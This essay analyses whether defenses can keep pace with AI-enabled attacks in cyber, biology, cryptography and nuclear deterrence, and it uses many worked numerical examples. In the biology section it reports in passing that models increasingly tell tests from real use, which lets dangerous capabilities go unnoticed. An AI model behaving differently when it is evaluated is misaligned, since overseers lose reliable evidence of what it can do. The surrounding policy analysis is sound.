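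Critics doubt that anybody can produce such figures. Blagden (2021) reviews the debate in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*. Scholars long held that mobility helps attackers and firepower helps defenders, but Keir Lieber showed that each helps both. Defenders need mobility to rush reserves to a threatened point, and attackers need firepower to break through before the reserves arrive. Death tolls from past wars cannot replace the missing figures. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* objects to taking comfort from a graph of conflict deaths with no clear long-run trend, because deaths also depend on how often leaders choose to fight and so do not measure the balance.

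Lieber's larger objection is that the balance between attack and defense rarely decides whether wars happen. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) examines railroads, the artillery and small arms revolution, the tank and nuclear weapons, and concludes that "perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war." Lieber also studied Prussia's wars of 1864–1871 and Germany's decisions to fight in 1914 and 1939, and found that in each case leaders attacked to improve their country's relative power and used whatever technology they had.

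Blagden replies that the balance between attack and defense affects whether a motive for war leads to one. Rivalry has many causes, but a government acts on it only if it expects an attack to succeed with tolerable losses. Blagden notes that even theorists who dismiss the balance rely on it to explain why oceans stop conquerors or when a blitzkrieg is likely to work. Drawing lessons from wars that took place is also a problem, because in every one of them at least one side thought its chances were good enough. Lieber's three cases therefore cannot show how many wars strong defenses prevented.

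Blagden's argument seems stronger, at least for judging an end state. Over several centuries, some party will probably have a motive to attack, and whether the arrangement survives will then depend on whether that party can. But Blagden agrees with the skeptics that a defensive posture is weak evidence of peaceful intentions, because aggressors hide their aims and can use defensive equipment to attack. The lower row of Jervis's table is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

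Better defense does not always make the world safer. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* gives the example of anti-ballistic missiles, which can be very destabilizing because a country with a reliable shield could attack without fearing retaliation. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. In this model, the states do best when defense has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to keep the peace. They do worse when attack has a large advantage, where war is likely but tends to be quick and do little damage. They do worst in between, where they have to arm heavily to deter attacks and the wars that still break out are large.

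Partial improvements in defense could leave states worse off than before. That risk matters less for judging whether an end state would last, because a quick war that does little damage would end the arrangement as surely as a long one if it left one side in control of superintelligence.

### When both sides try harder

Even if AI makes attackers and defenders more capable by the same factor, the balance between them can shift. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that growth on both sides often helps attackers first and defenders later. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because attackers can go around it, so building the second half is worth far more than building the first. France did not extend its Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940.

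Their model of an invasion makes this precise. An attacker can strike at any of ten points, and each point has room for at most one unit of force per side. Breaking through takes more than twice the defender's strength at that point, and the attacker loses two units for every unit it defeats there. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates. With one unit each, the attacker sends everything against a tenth of a unit and gets 0.8 units through. With three units each, it gets 1.2 through. With four, the figure falls back to 0.8, and with five, nothing gets through, because the defender now has half a unit everywhere. (The inputs are illustrative.)

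Flaws in software follow a similar pattern. Let a system contain N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds and repairs D. If neither side's finds depend on the other's, the attacker can expect to hold

A × (N − D)/N

flaws that the defender has missed. The table uses an invented stock of ten flaws. The middle column comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, and the last column adds a calculation of the chance that the attacker holds at least one usable flaw, assuming each side finds exactly the number given.

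| Flaws each side finds | Expected number only the attacker has | Chance the attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

If the harm grows with the number of flaws, more searching by both sides helps the defender once each side has found half of them. But if a single flaw is enough for a decisive attack, the defender gains almost nothing until it has found nearly every one. People who expect AI to eventually make software safe are assuming that defenders will find nearly all the flaws.

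The model assumes that the attacker and defender search for flaws independently, which may not be true. If they used the same AI tools and found the same five flaws, the attacker would have none left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe think highly optimized tools may well overlap more in what they find than human searchers do, which would favor the defender.

The other assumption is that nobody adds new flaws. Suppose developers add 20 a month and each stays open for three months, so 60 are open at any time. If AI helps developers write twice as much code of the same quality, defenders have to close each flaw in six weeks to keep the number at 60. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) warns that AI coding assistants can introduce vulnerabilities. Garfinkel and Dafoe are optimistic only if defenders find a large majority of flaws and do so faster than new ones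 appear.

### Slow patching

Finding a flaw protects people only after they install the repair, and publishing a repair also shows attackers where to look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need 30 days to exploit a published flaw and a hospital takes 20 days to install each repair. The hospital is never exposed. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, each flaw leaves the hospital exposed for 18 days. If AI also raises the number of published flaws from 10 to 100 a year, the hospital's total exposure goes from zero to 1,800 flaw-days a year. A company that installs every repair within two days still has no exposure.

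The same advance in AI can therefore help a well-run company and harm a badly run one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the time available to fix a flaw after its disclosure has already shrunk to days in some cases. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only companies that invest in defense. A company that spends nothing on defense is at a disadvantage against any attacker who spends something, even if the balance would favor defenders at higher levels of spending.

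This is a serious difficulty for an end state with many holders behind strong defenses. The average quality of those defenses matters less than how many important targets lag behind and what an attacker could reach through those targets.

### The attacker's dilemma

Security experts often say that defenders have to succeed every time and attackers only once. The reverse can also be true. An intruder usually needs to take several steps, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes, and each of them is an opportunity for detection. If an attack takes ten steps and each carries an independent 10% chance of discovery, the defender will catch 65% of attacks before they finish. If the chance per step is 20%, the figure is 89%. (These chances are invented.)

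Whether an attack is worthwhile for the attacker depends on the chance of being caught. If that chance is 65%, the gain from success has to be almost twice the loss from being caught. If it is 89%, the gain has to be more than eight times the loss. Large attacks tend to involve more steps and more people who could talk, so they may be easier to detect than small ones. That would help an end state that can tolerate petty crime but not a bid for dominance.

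However, the defender must notice an attack in time, know whom to blame, and be able to impose a loss that the attacker cares about. AI threatens the defender's ability to impose that loss. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists the usual arguments that AI favors attackers, including that they can tolerate failures and quickly try again. If attackers lose nothing when an attempt fails, one with a 35% chance of success per attempt has a 72.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Victims also can't punish an attack that leaves them powerless, even if they saw it coming.

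### One weak domain can be enough

Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every route an attacker could take, which may be impossible in some domains. For example, if a ship launches one interceptor at each incoming missile and 70% of interceptors hit (an invented rate), 3 missiles get through when 10 are fired and 30 get through when 100 are fired. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker, because interceptors cannot cover every route. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might eventually do so, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they consider this far from certain.

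The balance can also differ between domains in the same war. In 1914, as Jervis recounts, everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications protected fleets in port, so the navies prepared to defend themselves. The armies believed that whoever moved first would win, so they rushed to attack, and the stable balance at sea did not prevent the war on land.

The arithmetic for an end state is similar. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker can choose among five domains. The chance of a decisive attack is 0.01% a year in each of four domains and 2% in the fifth. The end state then has about a 13% chance of lasting a century. Halving the risk in the four safer domains leaves that chance at about 13%, while halving it in the fifth raises the chance to about 35%. Real attackers would make the contrast sharper, because they can give up on a well-defended domain and turn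 to a weak one.

An offensive advantage does not always have this effect. Garfinkel and Dafoe, for example, cite an argument that easy attacks in cyberspace can support defense in the physical world. The advantage has to be in a domain where a successful attack would change who holds what. Copying a leading AI model directly changes the distribution of AI capability, while stealing credit card numbers does not. For a halt or a managed agreement, the security of a few laboratories may therefore matter more than the security of the whole internet. If many actors hold advanced AI, the most dangerous domain is probably one in which a small group can kill a great many people, since Bostrom's argument about hatred and delusion applies there and threats would not deter everyone.

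### What the cyber evidence shows

The best evidence on defense comes from contests. In a challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code and repaired 61%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*. If an attacker independently found 77% of the same flaws, then by the formula above, about 30% of the total would be known to the attacker and unrepaired. This estimate is rough because planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, and AI has improved since.

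*Cybersecurity AI* tested AI agents in live contests where each side defended its own systems while attacking the other's. When the scoring required defenders to keep their services running, their success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers' rate of breaking in. This is evidence against the idea that attackers must always win, but it does not prove that the sides were equal. Both sides also worked under the same constraints, unlike hospitals and the criminals who attack them.

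Reports from the field are more worrying. In early November 2026, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both reports may be right, because the attacks in the second used old weaknesses that organizations had failed to fix, not the newly discovered ones.

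The NCSC said the attackers' tools gave them no new capability, but made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. It also said people originally designed these tools for "red teaming", in which friendly experts attack a system to test it. This supports placing AI in the upper row of Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive equipment look alike.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the earlier daily rate. Observers suspect that many of the breaches involved AI. The counts include only reported, successful attacks, so nobody can calculate a cost ratio from them without also knowing how many attacks failed and what each side spent. A surge over a few weeks would also be expected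 both at the start of Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern, when attackers gain first, and in a world where attackers keep the advantage permanently.

On December 1, the NCSC followed with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. The NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and to install patches within hours. The test measured only attack. The same models might be equally good at defense, but that will not help a hospital that takes weeks to install a patch.

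Defenders have traditionally had a huge advantage in cryptography, since scrambling a message takes almost no computation and unscrambling it without the key can be practically impossible. AI has begun to weaken some schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the attack, which effectively halves its key strength. One researcher and an AI model found it in 60 hours for about $100,000. Halving a key strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work needed to break it from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer.

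In September 2026, engineers using AI agents also raised the public record for breaking RSA, an older and widely used scheme, from 829-bit keys to 862 bits and then 896. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) quotes one of them, Stephen Weis of Anthropic, as saying that many organizations with large numbers of AI chips could now break 1024-bit keys.

Neither result means that cryptography can no longer be defended. The search exposed HAWK's weakness before anyone had deployed the scheme, and its designers withdrew it the next day, which is how a defender's search is supposed to work. Owners of short RSA keys can switch to longer ones, which take slightly more computation to use and far more to break, but switching does not protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored. Two years of expert review did not reveal how weak HAWK was,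 so a scheme that nobody has broken may still be weak, and an end state that relies on one such scheme would carry that risk.

### What the biological evidence shows

The evidence for biology is thinner and mostly concerns attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. This is better evidence than a written test, because people can know what to do in a laboratory without being able to do it.

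The trial is weak evidence about a lasting balance between attack and defense, though. A trial of this size can miss a substantial effect if few people succeed. If, hypothetically, eight people succeeded in one group of about 76 and 15 in another, the second group would have succeeded nearly twice as often, but the difference would not be statistically significant. The trial also tested novices, so it did not measure how much AI helps trained biologists, and it used models that are now well over a year old.

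Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, since failing to rule out a danger is different from finding one. They also warn that testing has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

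None of this measures defense. An estimate of the biological balance would need to compare the cost of making and spreading a pathogen with the cost of detecting it and protecting people in time. More effort on both sides may favor defenders in software, but there is reason to doubt that it would in biology. A software company can send a repair to millions of machines overnight, while a new vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to people one by one as the disease spreads. Defenders also cannot count on the list of possible pathogens being short enough to finish, although some protections, such as clean indoor air, work against many pathogens at once.

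For now, part of the protection comes from AI companies' safeguards, which work only while every company with a capable model keeps them in place. If a company could gain customers by dropping its safeguards and no law stopped it, keeping them would be voluntary restraint.

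## Whether defenses can be built and deployed in time

People can partly control the balance between attack and defense by choosing which technologies to develop first. A fast way of making vaccines is worth more if it exists before amateurs can design pathogens. Bostrom named this idea differential technological development in 2002. He advised slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that reduce the danger.

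In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for governments and research funders. They count three kinds of technology as reducing risk. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes bring similar benefits with less danger. For research on deadly viruses, better laboratory containment would be a safety technology, a vaccine would be a defensive one, and a method that needs no live virus would be a substitute.

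### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a political program on a similar idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. In a 2024 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he says places that are hard to invade tend to be freer. Switzerland's mountains protected it even when Nazi forces surrounded it. He wants technology to give everyone similar protection against armies, diseases, fraud and misinformation.

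Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, restates the program with the condition that defense must not depend on giving central authorities more power. He argues that these authorities are often the source of the danger, citing the disputed claim that research funded by major governments may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic. The condition rules out the "freedom tag" that Bostrom imagines in his essay on the vulnerable world, a device everyone would wear that would constantly upload video and audio for machines to interpret.

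Bostrom argues that a few people would use a weapon that is easy to obtain, whatever the consequences. If he is right, Buterin's proposal needs defenses that make such attacks survivable without anyone monitoring the attackers, and nobody has shown that such defenses exist for every weapon.

Many defensive tools also help attackers. In the interview, Buterin admires how Ukraine cheaply destroyed a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet without a navy. But he is wary of military technology because someone who starts building weapons to help Ukraine might find a year later that an army is using them in a very different war. He is more comfortable with clean indoor air, or solar power that lets a village manage without the grid, since neither is much use for attack.

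The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that defenders might not have enough time. If AGI were three years away and superintelligence another three, as some of his critics expected, defenders could not finish their work unless somebody also slowed the dangerous technology. He therefore suggests legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it. He also suggests creating the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if three international bodies signed a permit every week. Each permit would cover every chip, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

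Buterin calls both measures "temporary stopgaps" because he expects that what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. In his view, a halt can allow time for defenses but could not be the end state.

### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, also starts from falling costs but arrives at a different use of delay. She distinguishes rules about the most advanced systems from rules about a fixed ability, such as helping a novice make smallpox. The most advanced systems need ever larger data centers, which a government can find. But the cost of any fixed ability falls quickly once somebody has achieved it, so a ban has to cover more and more people.

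Toner compares this with a world in which bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even controls on real uranium, which people must enrich in large facilities, took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

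Toner instead proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone. She thinks it often lasts only a couple of years. During that time, governments could train hospitals and power companies to resist the coming attacks, stockpile protective equipment, and expand disease monitoring. She offers these measures as a sketch and says she is not an expert in either field. Temporarily delaying the release of powerful models would lengthen the buffer, as would forecasting dangerous abilities earlier.

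Suppose, with invented numbers, that the buffer lasts 24 months and that a defense takes 3 months to design, 9 to produce and 30 to adopt. The defense would be in place 18 months too late. Even if AI cut the design and production time to zero, it would still be 6 months late. Meeting the deadline would require faster adoption, which depends on budgets, training and public consent.

Each new dangerous ability also starts a new buffer. If society had a 95% chance (again an invented figure) of adapting to each ability in time, it would have a 36% chance of adapting in time to twenty in a row. A society that prepares only for the latest threat has to start again with the next, so *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) seems right to treat resilience, which it defines as the capacity to adapt, as something to build in its own right.

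Toner admits that buffers may be too short if AI advances very fast. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is less hopeful about applying the strategy to AI systems that escape human control, because people have no experience adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

### Drexler's defensive stability

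Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that advanced AI could do much of the work of defending states. It will let them design and build things on an unprecedented scale, including huge numbers of weapons with precisely limited capabilities. States would check those limits through "structured transparency", which reveals what the other side needs to know while protecting legitimate secrets. This would move rivals from Jervis's most dangerous world, where attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, to his most stable one. States would redirect the arms race toward defense instead of stopping it, so arms companies would not have to lose business.

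Drexler illustrates the choice with stylized payoffs, which are not estimates:

| | Rival seeks defensive stability | Rival seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **You seek defensive stability** | +95 for each | −100 for you, +100 for the rival |
| **You seek domination** | +100 for you, −100 for the rival | ±100? for each |

He says that informed, rational states would choose cooperation if they were confident in each other. With these numbers alone, they would not, because each state is in a prisoner's dilemma and does better by seeking domination whatever its rival does. If the rival cooperates, seeking domination brings 100 and cooperating brings 95. If the rival seeks domination, cooperating brings a certain −100, while seeking domination brings either +100 or −100, which averages 0 if the odds are even.

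Drexler's answer is that no state willingly accepts subordination, so the two lopsided outcomes are not really available. That is true only if the state under attack can do something about it. Let p be the chance that a bid for domination succeeds against a rival that has built strong defenses, and suppose that a failed bid leads to the race, worth 0 on average. An unanswered bid is then worth 100p, and being its target is worth −100p. Cooperation is better than an unanswered bid whenever p is below 95%, so even mediocre defenses would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust problem. Each side would need to be confident that the other will cooperate with a probability of at least

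p/0.95.

If half of all bids succeeded, each side would need 53% confidence in the other. If one in ten succeeded, 11% would do.

The result depends on there being little to gain by winning. Drexler expects abundance, so he assigns conquest only 5 extra points, but he concedes that this may undervalue the joy of crushing an adversary or recovering sacred national soil. If a leader valued domination at 200 (an invented figure), the race would be worth 50 on average, and an attempt at domination would be worthwhile whenever its chance of success exceeded 30%. Drexler's question mark also matters, because a race that might destroy both sides is worth less than 0, which makes cooperation easier to maintain.

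It is harder to assess whether such defenses are feasible. Drexler offers what he calls a truism: "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." This is nearly true by definition, since any successful attack could be blamed on resources being in the wrong place. The resources would have to be in position before an attack, while the technology that makes them possible is still new. Factories that can produce a million interceptors in one month could perhaps produce a million attack drones the next, so inspectors would need to keep watching the factories as well as the weapons.

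### From proof to patched software

Software is a good test of how much AI can shorten the time between inventing a defense and being protected by it. In formal verification, somebody writes a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, and a small, trusted program checks the proof. Ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody tries. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible ten-byte inputs, so a computer that tried a million per second would need about 38 billion years to try them all.

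Until recently, such proofs cost too much for most software. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines to cover 8,700 lines of code. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a language model can write nonsense without doing harm. The checker rejects the bad proof and the model tries again.

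Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its Claude model, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs cover 239 entry points that engineers use for testing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit normally without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, provided the computer behaves as modeled in the proof.

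The two efforts are not directly comparable, because the seL4 team proved that its program does what its specification says, a much stronger result than proving that it never crashes. For example, AI found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. A program can accept a forged certificate without crashing, so proving that it never crashes would not rule out this kind of flaw.

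In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and to state which properties they have proved. Keles notes that even seL4, a formally verified microkernel, turned out to have bugs despite years of expert scrutiny. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) work at Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification. In *The proof is in the spec*, they say that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the machine.

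However, this kind of proof is moving quickly from demonstrations to ordinary computers. The 123 libraries ran on a model of RISC-V, a relatively uncommon chip design. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof for a complete program on x86 chips, which are far more common. Both projects examined the compiled program that the machine runs, so nobody has to trust that the compiler translated the source code correctly.

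Verified software helps only if people adopt it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists adoption as a separate obstacle, alongside the cost of proofs and the lack of proof tools for old programming languages such as COBOL. In *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, Galois hopes that proofs will eventually free defenders from racing to patch each new flaw, but most software today has no proof, so its users still depend on patches.

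In April 2026, Anthropic tried to use an adaptation buffer. It gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, so that they could repair important software before similar models spread. A month later, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, and that progress now depended on how fast people could check and repair them.

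Anthropic also scans open-source software and tracks what happens to the flaws it reports. The table compares the counts from May, as quoted by the security site Openwall (2026), with those Anthropic (2026) published on its disclosure dashboard in November.

| Measured counts | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
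| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of patched flaws doubled, because reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches. The true backlog may be smaller, because some of the 3,225 reports that Anthropic sent without an independent check describe flaws that are not real, and Anthropic can miss repairs that maintainers don't announce. The security company VulnCheck also found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. On the other hand, the dashboard does not count how many users have installed each patch.

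Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down in reporting flaws because they needed more time to design patches. Companies repairing their own code with another Anthropic model fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. This difference suggests that repairs are delayed less by their difficulty than by a shortage of people with the time and authority to make them. Funding maintainers might therefore protect more people than building a better flaw finder, which would add to the backlog of unrepaired flaws.

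### Vaccines, air and gene synthesis

Protection can take longer in biology. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators did not authorize it until December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days out of about eleven months. Most of that time went on testing and manufacturing, and getting the vaccine to people took more time after that.

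Defenses that already work on the first day of an outbreak can make slower ones useful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person starts an outbreak, cases double every three days, and a vaccine takes 100 days. Cases could double 33 times before the vaccine arrived, enough in principle to infect everyone on Earth. If cleaner air lengthened the doubling time to six days, there would be roughly 100,000 cases when the vaccine arrived.

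Buterin's worst case in the interview is a plague in which each infected person infects 18 others, and stopping it would take several layers of such defenses. If each layer cut transmission by 60% (an invented figure), three layers would leave each person infecting 1.15 others, and the outbreak would keep growing. A fourth would cut that to 0.46, and the outbreak would die out. If each person infected only three others without any defenses, two layers would be enough.

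Filters and ultraviolet lamps could provide one layer of defense, and they require little of the people they protect. The problem is adoption, since the technology already exists. Buterin complains that everyone agrees in theory about cleaning indoor air but hardly anyone does it. He roughly estimates that many useful measures of this kind would cost governments at most $5 billion.

People may also refuse a defense. Buterin thinks vaccine mandates and compulsory distancing during Covid caused a political backlash that may last for decades. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which protective measures are voluntary. Pocket devices detect the virus in the air, and 60% of people put on masks when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. This is enough to end the outbreak because air filtering in buildings has already slowed it. Better filtering would make the plan less dependent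 on public cooperation, but the scenario assumes a disease that milder measures can stop.

Screening tries to prevent anyone from making a pathogen, rather than limiting its spread. Companies that synthesize DNA to order can check each request against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. Screening is cheap and the public hardly notices it, but an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen, or a machine for making DNA at home. A list of known dangers may also miss a newly designed one. Toner suggests rules like those in President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the screening framework, so this defense has already depended on who won an election.

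Drexler's version would be much harder to evade. He suggests that AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone makes a pandemic organism. He acknowledges that this sounds dystopian, but replies that dystopia has many possible sources and that AI will have to help govern such powers. The monitors would still hold great power, so a world that relied on them would resemble one with a single enforcer more than one with many holders of power behind strong defenses.

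### Defenses that need no new decision

A useful test for any proposed defense is whether it would keep working without new political decisions to maintain it. Almost all defenses need some upkeep, but if the upkeep pays for itself, it doesn't depend on a legislature voting for it every year. An office manager may keep replacing air filters because the staff catch fewer colds, but few people benefit this year from a warehouse of masks for a pandemic that may never come.

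| Defense | If nobody renews the political decision |
|---|---|
| Proof about a program | It holds while the program and the machine stay the same, but new code needs a new proof |
| Patching of open-source software | It slows or stops when volunteers leave or funding ends |
| Air cleaning in buildings | It continues where owners or occupants find it worth paying for |
| Stockpiles of masks and vaccines | They expire |
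| Screening of gene synthesis | Suppliers that would save money or win customers by dropping it can do so |
| Monitoring of all gene synthesis | It stops, or continues under whoever controls the monitors |
| Chips that need weekly permits | The chips stop |

Buterin's proposed chips are unusual because the restriction holds if nobody acts. Three bodies would have to sign every week to keep the data centers running, so a deadlock among them would cause a pause. But a state could still build chips without the lock, and industries that depended on the chips would press hard for the bodies to sign.

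Defensive acceleration as a whole has more trouble meeting the test. Buterin recognizes that many of the projects he favors have no natural business model, so he looks for new ways to fund them as public goods. Liability would help only while courts enforce it, because a company that could lose a lawsuit has its own reason to install patches. If new weapons keep appearing, somebody must keep choosing to pay for the next defense.

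Even a perfectly maintained defense can stop working. In ancient China, the Mohists, a school of philosophers, helped cities build better walls. According to the summary of Buterin's interview, the walls reduced the toll of invasions until siege technology overcame them. So it matters how much a defense assumes about the attack. A vaccine may fail against a virus altered to evade it, while clean air works against airborne pathogens nobody has designed yet. Similarly, a proof that no input can crash a program covers inputs no attacker has thought of, but it doesn't stop an attacker from persuading an employee to hand over the password.

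## Whether the threat of retaliation or sabotage keeps the peace

A state that cannot block an attack may still prevent one by threatening severe retaliation. Nuclear powers rely on this because none can reliably stop a large missile attack, but each can threaten to destroy whoever launches one. This deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a first attack. It is more stable if neither side would gain much by striking first in a crisis, because even a frightened government then has less reason to rush into an attack. It is also more stable if neither side would gain much by building more weapons, since an arms race could otherwise leave one side able to disarm the other.

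### A first strike on 100 launchers

Suppose a country has hidden 100 nuclear launchers, each with one missile, and a rival attacks them all at once. Destroying 90% of them leaves ten to retaliate, and destroying 99% leaves one. A single missile can destroy a city, so the attacker will want to know the chance that no launcher survives. If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', that chance is the probability of destroying any given launcher, raised to the hundredth power.

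| Launchers destroyed (invented rates) | Left on average | Chance that none is left | Gain that would justify the strike, as a multiple of the harm from retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 | 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 1.7 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.1 |

The last column adapts a formula from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which compares the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a strike succeeds, V the gain from success, and D the harm from retaliation if it fails. Striking beats doing nothing when πV exceeds (1 − π)D, so V must be more than (1 − π)/π times D. The paper's version also subtracts a fixed penalty for attacking. The table counts a strike as a failure if even one launcher survives.

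Raising the share of enemy launchers destroyed in a first strike from 90% to 99% turns a hopeless attack into a gamble that a desperate leader might take. A missile shield would help the attacker in the same way. If it stopped 90% of the missiles fired back, destroying 99% of the launchers would let through as few missiles as destroying 99.9% without a shield.

Real launchers would not survive or be destroyed independently, because one mistake by the attacker can spare many of them at once. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker's map shows only decoys, an attack that would otherwise leave one launcher leaves about 11 on average, and the attacker learns of the error only when the defender retaliates. The defender can also build more launchers. With 200, the chance that a 99% effective attack leaves none falls from 37% to 13%. If launchers and decoys cost less than the means of finding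 them, the attacker gains little by trying to keep up.

In a crisis, a government that would much prefer peace may still strike first if it fears being struck. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peace would do it no harm, being struck first would do 100 units of harm, and striking first would bring retaliation that does 90. It should then strike only if it is more than 90% sure that its rival is about to. If better targeting reduced the harm from retaliation to 30, it would need to be only a little more than 30% sure. Its rival would know this, and would have more reason to strike early too.

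### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

Some analysts fear that AI could raise the kill rate by finding submarines and mobile launchers, or could make missile defense nearly perfect. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. They worry more about how quickly such a state could invent and field new weapons than about any particular weapon.

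The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in a chapter of a RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. An attacker would have to destroy submarines, trucks, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously, in an operation that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. If the operation took a thousand independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time (invented figures), it would fully succeed only 37% of the time. Fearon does not see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the odds of success.

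Fearon also says a worried defender could cut its command systems off from outside networks more thoroughly, multiply decoys, or move missile submarines into large lakes, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs that arrive by other routes, such as underwater drones or smuggling. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses. A cyberattack that disabled a country's command systems would probably do so only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

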